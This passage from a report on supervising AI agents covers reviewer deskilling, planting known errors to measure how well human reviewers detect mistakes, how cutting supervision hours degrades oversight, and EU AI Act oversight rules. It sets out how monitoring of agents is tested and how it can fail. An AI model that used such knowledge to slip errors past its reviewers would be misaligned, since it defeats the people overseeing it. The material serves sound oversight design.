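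Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. That difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows a drop to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill.

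Experiments on learning have also had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that software engineers who learned a new code library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. It also describes an experiment in which access to AI raised people's scores on a test they took without it. Those who had asked the AI to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that, with logic puzzles, later performance depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. None of these studies followed people who supervise agents, so the idea that supervision itself weakens their skills is plausible but unproven.

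Better tools and fewer, more important decisions can raise the quality of each hour of supervision, which is the best reply to Mitchell and colleagues. For example, a screen could show which requirements nobody has tested, and a reviewer with ten important approvals a day could study each one properly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people found more defects after feedback without checking more often, which supports this reply. In the small test of AgentGUI, people became faster and more accurate at looking up facts in agents' logs.

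But a better interface doesn't always help people find more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface for their web-browsing agent, and 12 participants found errors faster with it than with the old one, but they were not meaningfully more accurate and were more confident when they missed an error. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools can help, but argue that no interface can prevent fatigue in long sessions or replace missing expertise. They want people to regularly do some of the work without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of manual control in every shift.

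For the invoice agent, this could mean that a bookkeeper processes 20 invoices a week by hand. At six minutes each, that adds two hours of fixed work. The practice may not catch any errors that week, so a company trying to reduce supervision hours would be tempted to cut it first.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

A company can measure its detection rate by planting errors that it already knows about. Someone other than the reviewer copies correct invoices, changes an amount or an account in each, and mixes the copies in with the invoices awaiting review. The accounting system must be unable to pay them. If the bookkeeper finds 30 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is 60%, with a margin at 95% confidence of

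1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) = 0.136

or about 14 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. Reducing the margin to five points would take 369 planted errors.

Even the rough figure is useful. The earlier examples assumed that the bookkeeper notices 80% of errors. If the real figure is 60%, the upper bound on the error rate after 20 clean checks is 23% instead of 17%, and checking an invoice from a new vendor prevents an average loss of $6 instead of $8. The company could test its reviewers on exceptions in the same way, instead of assuming, as Chatrath and colleagues did, that they get 90% right.

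Other industries already run such tests. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, mention that US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents only the examiner knows. They propose similar tests for the people who review agents' activity at leading AI companies. Researchers have tested those companies' automated monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who handle what the monitors flag.

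The result depends on which errors the company plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. Suppose the bookkeeper's 50 planted errors were half large and half small, and she found 20 of the large ones and 10 of the small ones. If 80% of the agent's real errors are small, her detection rate in practice is

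0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

The planted errors should therefore resemble the agent's real ones, including those discovered only through silent corrections. If the company copied only errors that reviewers had caught before, the test would be too easy.

The company should also count false alarms, because a bookkeeper who rejected every invoice would find all the planted errors. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the wrong ratings and rejected 10% of the correct ones.

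Planted errors can change how people behave. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how well reviewers detect real errors, because reviewers act differently when they suspect a test. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting five errors a week among the 290 invoices the bookkeeper reads would probably do little harm, and would add up to 50 planted errors in ten weeks. The company should tell staff that it plants errors, but not when.

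Mitchell and colleagues point out that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to rate employees. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

### When fewer hours become a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people have to meet a target for it. Suppose the manager of the company with three agents orders supervision cut from 100 hours a week to 80, a reduction of 1,200 minutes. The engineers start skimming code changes in 15 minutes instead of 30, which saves 600 minutes. Everyone also stops recording corrections, which removes another 610 minutes from the total.

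The company has met its target on paper, but people still make the repairs, so they are working only ten hours less. Staff could lower the reported hours further by approving requests without reading them or by leaving errors for the warehouse to fix.

To show such changes, the company should report hours alongside the share of work that people read in each stratum, the detection rate and the number of errors that reached users. Suppose 20 of the 200 foreign-currency invoices each week are wrong. The table shows three ways to halve the review time.

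| Foreign-currency invoices (invented) | Review minutes | Share read | Detection rate | Errors that reach suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 800 | 100% | 60% | 8 |
| Skim every invoice | 400 | 100% | 35% | 13 |
| Read half of them | 400 | 50% | 60% | 14 |
| Read half after the agent's errors fall to 10 | 400 | 50% | 60% | 7 |

The hours are the same in all three cases, but only the improved agent saves the company time without letting more errors through. If people skim, the share read stays at 100%, so the company needs the detection rate to notice the change. Errors that reach suppliers matter most but are the slowest to appear and the hardest to count, because a supplier may complain months later or not at all. The company should assign each error to the week in which the agent made it, and treat recent counts as too low.

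A company can still try to reduce its supervision hours if it first sets a minimum detection rate and a minimum share of work that reviewers must read in each stratum. Someone whose bonus or budget doesn't depend on the result should measure both the detection rate and the share read. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should oversee the work, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

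### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but doesn't specify a number of hours. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures suited to the system's risks, autonomy and use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect problems, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

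Article 14 sets a minimum number of people in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum.

The EU postponed these rules in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.
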